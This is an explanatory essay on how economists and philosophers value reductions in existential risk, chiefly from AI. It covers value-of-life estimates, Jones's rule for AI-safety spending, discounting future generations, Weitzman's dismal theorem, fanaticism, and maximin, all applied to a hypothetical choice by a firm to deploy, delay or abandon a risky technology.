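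The value of a statistical life (VSL) does not settle whether extinction is as bad as 8 billion separate deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked for evidence in government spending on asteroid defence. She put American spending at $3 billion, a generous estimate that includes a 2022 mission that knocked a harmless asteroid off its path. She guessed that this spending had halved a yearly risk of about 2.4 in a million that an asteroid would destroy the United States or a large part of it. Over ten years, that would lower the risk by 1.2 in 100,000 and save an expected 4,000 or so American lives, at roughly $0.75 million each. That is about a twentieth of the transport department's VSL.

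Chevalier suggests that spending may be low because the public thinks extinction is less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or because people are poor at judging tiny probabilities. The second explanation seems more likely. In a 2023 survey she cites, 60% of American adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority, and only 9% opposed it. In any case, low spending is better evidence about budgets than about the value of survival.

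### The invented decision in dollars

Delay halves the 1% chance of extinction, which avoids an expected loss of $40 trillion and costs society $0.8 trillion. Each person in the world gives up $100 on average for a benefit worth $5,000.

Waiting two years would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction only from 1% to 0.99%, because its $0.8 trillion cost is 0.01% of the $8,000 trillion loss from extinction. Delay saves 40 million lives on average, so it is worthwhile if a life is valued at more than $20,000. Reducing the $1 million value of a life by as much as asteroid budgets suggest would not change that conclusion. A better argument against delay would be that waiting achieves nothing, for example because nobody would use the two years to make the technology safer.

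Whether to abandon the technology is a much closer question. Compared with delay, abandonment removes the other 0.5 points of risk, worth another $40 trillion at $1 million per life, but gives up another $99.2 trillion of benefits. It becomes the best option once a life is worth more than $2.48 million. One million dollars is rather low by official standards. World output per person is roughly a sixth of America's, so scaling the American VSL in proportion to income gives a world average of about $2.4 million, almost exactly at the threshold. Using the full American figure for everyone would make abandonment clearly the best option. The VSL is therefore enough to settle whether a cheap precaution is worthwhile, but for a very expensive one the result depends on which defensible figure an official chooses.

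### A programme for governments

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to real policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they take their main probabilities for the next century from Ord: 10% for a catastrophe from AI, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% risk. Spread evenly over the century, that risk is 1.85% a decade. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

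Their programme would fund vaccines and protective equipment, a network to detect new pathogens in waterways, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the transport department's range for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.

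They then discount the $1.27 trillion, counting future benefits for less than present ones. At 7% a year for ten years, it shrinks to $646 billion, still well above the cost. These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Under milder ones (a 0.5-point cut in risk, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. Neither figure counts lives saved abroad.

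The 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk is the least well-supported number. Shulman and Thornley judge that, in a vast set of possible worlds that fit our evidence about this one, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. On their harsh assumptions, the programme stops paying for itself if the true cut is below about 0.06 percentage points, and nobody can measure a difference that small.

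The programme's pandemic measures have better support. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost. They also account for most of the programme's spending. AI safety gets at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk they start from. Their calculation so far does not show how much more would be worth spending on AI.

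### A rule for spending on AI safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to answer that question. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and may cause extinction once, at the end of a period of about ten years. A typical person has income y and spends x of it on making AI safer. The risk δ(x) falls as spending rises. What remains, c = y − x, gives utility u(c) now, and surviving gives future utility V, multiplied by a discount factor β. The person chooses x to maximise

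u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, so that

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives the spending rule:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side compares safety spending with consumption. On the right, η is effectiveness, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second term is the risk itself, and the third is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million is about 180 times average American consumption of $56,000 a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the rule gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%.

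How effective spending is also depends on the amount, so Jones specified how quickly money reduces the risk in a full version of the model from March 2025. In its baseline, the risk starts at 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75%. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

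| Assumption | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
| Share of risk that money can remove: 20% / 80% | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes: 20% / 80% | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| Value of a life: $5 million / $15 million | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Years until the danger arrives: 5 / 20 | 16.9 / 10.2 |

Spending falls when safety work is much less productive than in the baseline, because the money buys too little, and also when it is much more productive, because less money is needed.

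Sometimes the best amount is zero. This happens when even the first dollar spent on safety buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. In Jones's approximation, that is the case if

ξ × T × W < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years available and W is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If safety work were five times less effective, the result would be 0.6 and the country should spend nothing. A starting risk of 0.1% instead of 1% would have the same effect.

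Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the starting risk evenly from 0% to 2% and varying the other main assumptions as well. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. But each run finds the best amount for someone who already knows the values assumed in that run. A government that doesn't know which run describes its world needs the single amount with the highest expected value, which may not be 8.1%. Jones also chose the ranges rather than measuring them.

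Jones's conclusions are more cautious than the baseline. The abstract of the published chapter supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. On slides from August 2025, Jones called spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, "straightforward" to justify. An article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school again gives the recommended minimum as 1% of GDP, now more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that he could not give the exact number but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

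### Objections to Jones's rule

The economist Danial Lashkari, who was the discussant for Jones's paper at a conference, called it "admirably bold" in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* but doubted that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. In the invented decision, the safety measure is the delay itself, and the main loss is that benefits arrive late. Jones's rule covers only research budgets, so it leaves out that loss. In his 2024 paper on growth, which a later section discusses, Jones considers how much risk to accept for the benefits of AI.

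Lashkari also questioned the probabilities. Jones points to a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Such answers depend on how the question is framed and which dangers come easily to mind, and the survey's critics complain that its organisers were already worried about extinction. Jones's baseline of 1% is well below the survey's figures, which answers part of this objection. But spending under Jones's rule falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%, so it still matters whether the true figure is nearer 1% or 0.1%.

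Lashkari makes two more points about what the model leaves out. It includes only one decision, whereas real governments learn about the danger as they adopt the technology and can change course. It also counts only deaths, so it cannot account for a catastrophe that everyone might survive, such as a permanent concentration of power. Including such catastrophes would probably raise the best level of spending, while including the chance to learn could raise or lower it.

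Jones supports his large numbers by comparing them with the response to Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Lashkari replied that Covid was plainly killing people and that everyone knew what the countermeasures cost, neither of which is true of extinction from AI. He also suggested a comparison with climate change, which the United States spends about 0.6–1.2% of GDP to limit. That is close to Jones's minimum but far below his baseline.

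### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

If a government spent 15.8% of GDP on AI safety, it would have less left to prevent pandemics and nuclear war. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) shows that it could then be wrong to fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs.

Suppose a country faces two possible catastrophes, each of which would make it permanently poorer. It would permanently give up as much as 60% of its consumption to prevent the first, which would cost 20%. It would give up as much as 20% to prevent the second, which would cost 10%. Each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but if people value money much more when they are poor, the country should pay to prevent only the first.

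To find the best combination, Martin and Pindyck convert each benefit w and each cost τ from shares of consumption into changes in utility:

B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

In these formulas η has a different meaning from the one in Jones's rule. It measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The country should pick the set of projects with the highest value of

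(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

With η = 3, the first project has B = 5.25 and K = 0.56, and the second has B = 0.56 and K = 0.23. Preventing only the first catastrophe scores 6.25/1.56 = 4.0, while preventing both scores 6.81/(1.56 × 1.23), or about 3.5.

Martin and Pindyck summarise the rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". Paying for one project leaves the country poorer, so paying for the next does more harm. A poorer country also has less consumption to lose in a second catastrophe. The best set of projects may not include the one that is most valuable on its own. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the best policy is to prevent only the two lesser ones, although preventing the worst would be right if the country could afford only one project.

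None of this matters much for small projects. Shulman and Thornley's programme costs about 0.1% of American GDP a year, and the delay in the invented decision costs less than 1% of one year's world output, so officials can judge each on its own. They could not judge Jones's baseline or the $100 trillion cost of abandonment that way. Many small projects can also add up to a large one. With η = 2, a country facing a long list of identical dangers, each worth 2% of consumption to prevent and costing 1.5%, should prevent only about 17 of them.

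People survive the catastrophes in this model. Each danger makes it more valuable to prevent the others, because people who expect to be poorer expect to feel each further loss more keenly. With extinction, other dangers can make prevention less valuable, because people saved from an AI catastrophe might die in a nuclear war soon afterwards. The more likely the war, the fewer years of life AI safety can be expected to save. Jones's discount factor β can allow for this.

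### Future generations and discounting

The calculations so far have counted mainly people who are already alive. Jones also added one future generation as large as the present population. He counted a newborn's life as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so including this generation triples the value of survival. Optimal spending on AI safety then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, and the average across the simulations rises from 8.1% to 18.4%.

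Beyond one generation, the monetary value of avoiding extinction depends mostly on the discount rate. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies have used rates between 2% and 7% a year. Over a century, a 3% rate divides the value of a benefit by 19, and a 7% rate divides it by almost 870. Agencies discount partly because money invested today grows, and partly because people prefer good things sooner. The second reason is harder to defend when the benefits go to other people, and some economists argue that a generation's welfare should not count for less merely because it comes later.

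In the invented decision, suppose that 130 million people, close to the present number, are born every year for as long as humanity survives, and that each life is worth $1 million at birth. At a discount rate r, all future lives together are worth $130 trillion divided by r. The total loss from extinction is that amount plus the $8,000 trillion for people alive today.

| Discount rate | Total loss from extinction | Value of avoiding a 0.5% risk | Best option |
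|---|---|---|---|
| Future people not counted | $8,000 trillion | $40 trillion | Delay |
| 7% | $9,900 trillion | $49 trillion | Delay |
| 3% | $12,300 trillion | $62 trillion | Delay |
| 2% | $14,500 trillion | $73 trillion | Delay |
| 1% | $21,000 trillion | $105 trillion | Abandon |
| 0.1% | $138,000 trillion | $690 trillion | Abandon |

Delay is better than immediate deployment in every row. Abandonment becomes better than delay when the discount rate falls to about 1.1%, because avoiding a 0.5% risk of extinction is then worth more than the extra $99.2 trillion that abandonment costs. An official could reach that point without choosing an unusually low rate, since a 3% discount rate is in effect only 1% if incomes and the VSL both grow by 2% a year. But the table fixes the technology's benefits at $100 trillion. If future people would also enjoy them, that figure should rise as the discount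 rate falls, which would make abandonment less attractive.

Without discounting, the loss from extinction would be infinite if humanity would otherwise last forever. The other dangers humanity faces limit this loss, because a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year reduces expected future lives in much the same way as a 0.1% discount rate. Weitzman's theorem, explained in the next section, shows another way an expected loss can grow without bound.

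Shulman and Thornley think very large values for the future are a poor basis for government policy. Longtermists, people especially concerned about humanity's distant future, often argue that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. On that premise, almost any sacrifice today would be worth making for a tiny reduction in existential risk. In the last row of the table, even a one-in-a-million reduction is worth $138 billion. Governments might have to pay scientists to stay out of risky fields, or keep colonies underground, permanently isolated from the rest of the world, to rebuild civilisation after a disaster. They would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democracy could adopt such a policy and keep it, because most citizens care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

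They think longtermists should campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would. The best measures for protecting future generations, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure tends to reduce the risk by less. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. Early detection that halves the second chance would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 points once the laboratories are safer.

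Cost-benefit analysis can also include what citizens are willing to pay to benefit future people. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could wait out a catastrophe. People's views on extinction can also change. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23% of people thought extinction was uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. That share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

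The claim that ordinary analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much is plausible for research and monitoring, where the cheapest measures achieve most of the reduction. It is less convincing when removing the remaining risk is very expensive. In the hypothetical decision, a government that counted only living people would choose delay and accept a 0.5% chance of extinction, while one that gave future generations overwhelming weight would abandon the technology to remove that chance too.

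## What if the worst outcome is too large or too uncertain to average?

An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, and for an existential catastrophe either number may be unknown. If nobody knows how large the loss could get, the expected loss may be infinite, or may depend almost entirely on a limit that an analyst picked. If nobody knows the probability, the expected loss can't be calculated.

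### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) describes dangers for which the expected loss has no finite value. Its "dismal theorem" was about climate change, but the argument applies to any danger that could ruin the whole world and has no known upper limit. The argument depends on how much people value money when they have almost none, and on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse.

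Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth C^(−η) to someone with consumption C, where η has the same meaning as in Martin and Pindyck's rule. With η = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. The value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, the probability of an event falls at least exponentially as the event gets more extreme, while in a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly.

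Weitzman sets present consumption at 1 and writes future consumption as e^y, so y = −1 is a fall to 37% of today's level and y = −10 is a fall to about 1/22,000. The amount people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of consumption in the future is

β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of each outcome and β is a discount factor. If f is a bell curve of known width, the total is finite. With a power-law tail it is infinite. Suppose η is 2 and the density shrinks with the tenth power of y. Going from y = −10 to y = −20 divides the density by about 1,000 but makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times as valuable, so worse outcomes add more and more to the total.

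Fat tails are hard to rule out. Even if growth follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Allowing for the error in that estimate produces a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but the total remains infinite for any finite amount of data.

Nobody would actually pay an infinite price, so Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. The floor depends on a number λ, which works like the value of a statistical life but stands for the survival of civilisation, in multiples of average consumption. With η = 2, the share x of consumption that people would give up to remove a 0.5% chance of catastrophe satisfies

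1/(1 − x) = 1 + 0.005λ

In the invented decision, delay removes 0.5 percentage points of risk whatever the value of λ. The largest share of their consumption that people should pay for that delay does depend on λ, which nobody knows how to measure. Weitzman puts λ at roughly 100 for one person's life, which gives 33%. He thinks the figure for civilisation should be much higher. A λ of 1,000 gives 83%, and 10,000 gives 98%.

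Weitzman lists about half a dozen other dangers that might belong in the same class, including engineered organisms, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He thinks climate change is the most worrying, though he admits this may be "little more than raw intuition". His case for worrying less about asteroids is stronger, because astronomers know a lot about their orbits and past collisions, which limits the tail of the probability distribution. Powerful new technologies have no such record, so by this test AI looks more like climate change than asteroids.

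### How far the theorem reaches

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which he set out more fully in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, which Nordhaus thinks is unrealistic. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^(−1,000,000).

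The tail must also be fat enough for the theorem to apply. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to C^k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra dollar is finite if k + 1 is greater than η. To estimate k, Nordhaus used the worst ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimate was about 4.2 for all the disasters and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With k at 3, the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found evidence of a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply.

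This is decent evidence about national disasters but much weaker evidence about existential risk. In every case in the data, the rest of the world could still trade, send aid or take in refugees. The data could not include a collapse of the whole world.

Nordhaus's more useful point is that the theorem does not compare policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes would not affect which policy is best. He suggests checking whether the best decision stops changing as analysts include rarer events. Suppose planners keep buildings 100 metres from a fault because of the earthquakes they expect once a century. They repeat the analysis for earthquakes expected once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the best distance hardly changes, they can stop the analysis there. If it keeps growing as they include rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the analysis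 gives no best distance.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that an analyst can easily remove the infinity by putting a limit on the damage or on how much people value their last dollar. But the result then depends on the limit, and small technical choices can change it enormously. He still wanted economists to use cost-benefit analysis, but to try several assumptions about extreme losses and tell politicians when the results differed. Nordhaus came close to this view in his final version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), where he found no universal rule for when to use cost-benefit analysis.

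The invented decision has a finite expected loss because it sets the loss from extinction at $8,000 trillion. Weitzman's objection still applies to that figure. Counting future generations at a low discount rate made it 17 times larger, which changed the best option from delay to abandonment.

### Fanaticism

A finite loss can also be so large that recalls, penalties and bankruptcy hardly matter beside it. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, and each lived for a century, there would be 10^16 future lives, a figure Bostrom has used. Valued at $1 million each, without discounting, those lives are worth $10^22. Abandoning the technology at a cost of $100 trillion would then be worthwhile if doing so removed a one in 100 million chance of extinction. It would be worth giving up the firm's entire $500 billion value to cut the risk by one in 20 billion.

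Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse, and however good an outcome is, a tiny chance of some enormous benefit is even better. Most people find this hard to accept. It also gives little practical guidance, because an advocate of the technology could reply that it has a one in a million chance of preventing some later extinction. With 10^16 lives at stake, that guess would outweigh everything else just as the first one did.

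There is nonetheless a serious case for accepting fanaticism. Suppose a government can save a million people for certain, but is offered a trade that multiplies the number saved by ten and lowers the chance of success by 1% of its current value. Accepting looks obviously right, and so does accepting the next trade on the same terms. After 2,000 trades, the government will almost certainly save nobody, but has about a one in 540 million chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people.

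Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that theories can treat tiny chances of enormous outcomes in only three ways, all unattractive. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough gain. A timid theory sometimes permits people to turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The remaining theories deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Francis's *Summary* of the paper illustrates timidity with someone who runs out of toilet paper because a car might hit them on the way to the shops.

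*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the reckless option is the least bad. People who reject fanaticism must decline trades that look attractive. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their choices may have to depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. They may also fail to rank gambles the way they know they would if they learned more.

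These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that a government should act on a guessed probability of one in 100 million. Such guesses are usually far less reliable than the estimates they would override. The case for reducing existential risk also doesn't always depend on fanaticism. In the invented decision, delay does more good than harm even if only living people count, and it reduces the risk by half a percentage point, which is not tiny.

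### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk proposes a rule that doesn't require putting any value on the future. The rule, often called "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. If the technology is the only danger, that probability is 99% if the firm deploys now, 99.5% if it delays and 100% if it abandons the technology. Abandonment therefore ranks first, then delay, then immediate deployment.

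The rule doesn't require an estimate of how bad extinction is, so the dismal theorem does not affect it. It doesn't always require exact probabilities either, because engineers may know that one design is safer than another without knowing how safe either is. For someone who thinks enough people will live in the future, the rule gives nearly the same results as maximising expected value.

Its weakness is that it treats all acceptable outcomes as equal. A world war that killed a billion people would count as acceptable if humanity later recovered. Taken literally, it also shares a drawback with lexicographic methods, because no benefit could make up for even a tiny extra risk of extinction. Bostrom proposed it only as a rule of thumb, since people have moral aims besides preventing the worst catastrophes. It works best for choosing between options whose other effects are similar.

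### Limits on value and on probability

One of the two main ways to avoid fanaticism while still averaging over outcomes is to put an upper limit on value, so that each further life adds less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving N people is N/(N + 10 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A tiny chance of saving any number of people is then worth very little. An upper limit also removes the infinity in the dismal theorem, and a thin-tailed danger can then sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

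The drawback of this formula is that it makes decisions timid. Saving a trillion people for certain is worth 0.9901, while a 99% chance of saving 10,000 trillion is worth 0.9900. A government that used the formula would turn down the second option, although it offers almost the same chance of saving 10,000 times as many people. If the limit covers everyone who ever lives, the value of saving someone today also depends on how many people lived well in the past, including in ancient Egypt.

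The other remedy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. This is simple, and officials already do it when they leave very unlikely emergencies out of a risk assessment. But ten scenarios that each have a one in two million chance would all be ignored, even though their combined probability is five times the threshold. If 10,000 firms each imposed an extinction risk just below one in a million, the combined risk would be nearly 1%, yet each firm would ignore its share. Weitzman objected to the same habit in climate economics, where analysts treated small, imprecise probabilities as zero.

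Ignoring small probabilities also rules out many ordinary precautions. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, points out that it is hard to find a view that undermines mainstream work for the long-term future without also undermining voting, wearing seat belts or building safer nuclear reactors. But he calls it naive to put existential risk first when the chance of preventing extinction is only one in a quadrillion. A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would not change the invented decision, because no sensible threshold would exclude a risk of 0.5%.

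### Choosing without probabilities

The invented firm knows that its risk is 1% or 0.5%. A real firm might know only that extinction is possible. It can still sometimes reach a decision through what Sunstein calls breakeven analysis, which means checking whether an option would be worthwhile at every probability in the possible range. Suppose the risk from immediate deployment is between 0.1% and 5%, and delay would halve it. Delay is then worth between $4 trillion and $200 trillion and costs $0.8 trillion, so it beats immediate deployment throughout the range. Abandonment would remove the other half of the risk, which is also worth between $4 trillion and $200 trillion, but it would cost another $99.2 trillion, so the method cannot settle the choice between abandonment and delay.

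If the range is too wide even for that, someone might treat all the possible outcomes as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, since having no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another doesn't make them equally likely. The result also depends on how people divide up the outcomes. With two outcomes, extinction and survival, the chance of extinction is 50%. If survival is split into commercial success and commercial failure, it drops to 33%.

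Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, avoids probabilities altogether. The philosopher John Rawls defended the rule for special circumstances, and in Sunstein's account he gave three conditions:

- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or have very little confidence in them.
- They care very little about anything they might gain beyond what maximin guarantees.
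- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree. He was writing about how people would choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it, and did not recommend the rule for everyday use.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy in 2006. In his example, a person must choose between two options without knowing the odds. Option A leads to either receiving $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either receiving $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Choosing B seems sensible, because the extra $50 matters little and being shot matters a great deal. Gardiner argued that society should take precautions against the worst case when all of Rawls's conditions hold. He thought climate change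 and genetically modified crops were good candidates.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be credible. Without this requirement, anyone could block a technology by imagining a disaster. But the requirement reintroduces probabilities, as Sunstein notes, because someone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic must have some idea how likely it is. Gardiner's principle therefore applies when people know enough to take a danger seriously but not enough to estimate its probability.

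### Problems with preparing for the worst

Economists often complain that maximin makes sense only for infinitely risk-averse people. In their example, someone who followed maximin would turn down an option with a 99.9999% chance of a wonderful life and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible one for a life that was certain to be bad, but less bad than the terrible one. Sunstein thinks the objection fails under pure Knightian uncertainty, because the example includes probabilities that people don't have in that situation. The objection does work when people know that the probability of the danger is within a low range, such as 0.02% to 0.05%. Sunstein thinks regulators usually have at least a range, so this limits maximin to rather few decisions.

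Sunstein's stronger objections concern what people would give up by taking precautions. If they could remove a possible catastrophe for $1, nobody would need a principle to justify doing so, but real precautions usually require larger sacrifices. Removing every worst case from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in income, health and safety. Doing the same for pandemics might require everyone to stay at home indefinitely. Gardiner thinks the costs of limiting climate change are manageable, but Sunstein replies that following maximin would mean much higher energy prices, more unemployment and more poverty.

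Precautions can also have worst cases. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, argue that this makes Rawls's conditions a poor model for climate policy. Rawls imagined one chooser with two clearly defined options, but climate policy involves many choosers, and nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like. A policy that is too ambitious might also bring to power a government that stops cutting emissions. If both action and inaction could end in catastrophe, following maximin no longer means taking precautions.

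Past applications of maximin are not encouraging either. Besides Gardiner's genetically modified crops, Sunstein mentions the philosopher Jon Elster, who used the rule to argue against nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein writes that both examples now "look badly out of date". They suggest that people who think they are in complete uncertainty may know more than they realise, or could soon find out more. They don't refute the rule, since a gamble can be unwise even if it turns out well.

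Sunstein was more sympathetic to precaution in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), where he argued for precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may also put off measures that have immediate costs but bring benefits much later. In the 2024 essay, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities.

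### Maximin in the invented decision

If the firm deploys now or delays, the worst outcome is extinction. If it abandons the technology, the worst outcome is the loss of $100 trillion of benefits. Under maximin the firm should therefore abandon the technology, whether the chance of extinction is 1% or one in a billion.

If abandonment is not possible, maximin gives the firm no reason to delay. The rule ignores probabilities, so a 1% chance of extinction counts the same as a 0.5% chance. A common way to break such ties is to compare the next-worst outcomes. Short of extinction, the worst result of deploying now is a $50 billion recall, while delay costs at least $800 billion. The tie-breaker therefore favours immediate deployment, even though it carries twice the chance of extinction.

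Even the argument for abandonment holds only if no other danger exists. Bostrom points out that nobody can reduce the chance of extinction to zero, because a natural disaster could always destroy humanity. If extinction is the worst outcome of every option, he concludes, people who follow maximin should choose whatever would be best if the world were about to end.

Gardiner's version does slightly better because it includes the cost of precautions. Delay costs an average of $100 for each person in the world, which people might well care little about. Abandonment costs $12,500 each, most of a year's output per person, so it fails Rawls's second condition. But delay does not remove the worst case, so a strict reading of the principle supports neither option. A looser reading, that society should take cheap measures to make a credible catastrophe less likely, would support delay. That rule is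 sensible, but it is close to a rough cost-benefit analysis.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, proposes a rule between expected value and maximin. The rule weights each outcome according to its probability and how it ranks against the others. A cautious person gives worse outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them, but still counts the better ones.

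For an option with one good and one bad outcome, the calculation is

value = bad outcome + r(p) × (good outcome − bad outcome)

where p is the probability of the good outcome. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², a 99.5% chance of survival gets a weight of about 99%, and extinction gets a weight of 1% instead of 0.5%. The table applies this to the invented decision, treating dollars as a measure of value and leaving out the recall, which is too small to matter.

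| Option | Loss with r(p) = p | Loss with r(p) = p² | Loss with r(p) = p³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | $80 trillion | $159 trillion | $238 trillion |
| Delay two years | **$41 trillion** | **$81 trillion** | $120 trillion |
| Abandon | $100 trillion | $100 trillion | **$100 trillion** |

Unlike maximin, this rule always ranks delay above immediate deployment here. It ranks abandonment above delay once the exponent exceeds about 2.5, at which point a small chance of extinction gets roughly two and a half times its normal weight.

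Buchak argues that policymakers should lean towards caution because they do not know how future people feel about risk, and in her view nobody should take a risk on behalf of strangers unless every reasonable person would take it. Attitudes to risk also matter most for a gamble that happens only once, because good and bad luck cannot even out. Both points apply to extinction. But she thinks reasonable people can differ widely in how cautious they are, and she does not say exactly where caution becomes excessive. The choice between delay and abandonment depends on whether that point is above or below 2.5. Her rule also needs probabilities, so it can replace maximin only where people can at least roughly estimate them.

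### Extinction as an absolute limit

Some people think that no benefit could justify any risk of extinction. The best argument for this concerns harm that could spread everywhere. In a passage Sunstein quotes, Nassim Taleb and colleagues argue that we cannot justify exposing an entire system to a poorly understood danger merely because current models predict no harm, since the models may have left out the variables that matter.

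The usual objection to giving one aim absolute priority is that people would have to accept huge losses everywhere else for a trivial improvement in that aim. The economist David Kelsey replies that this objection is weaker when people can only rank outcomes and cannot say how far apart they are, because "huge" and "trivial" then have no meaning. Sunstein answers that decision-makers often can say how far apart outcomes are. Officials weighing existential risk may disagree about the exact value of human survival, but they can still see that removing a one in a trillion risk is a small gain and that $100 trillion is a large loss.

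An absolute limit makes more sense as a rule for people who have reason to distrust their own calculations. Drivers who never drink beforehand do not have to judge whether they are sober enough while alcohol is impairing their judgement. A firm with billions of dollars at stake has a similar reason not to re-estimate the risk of human extinction from its technology before every launch. Following such a rule gives up little if a safer option provides nearly the same benefits.

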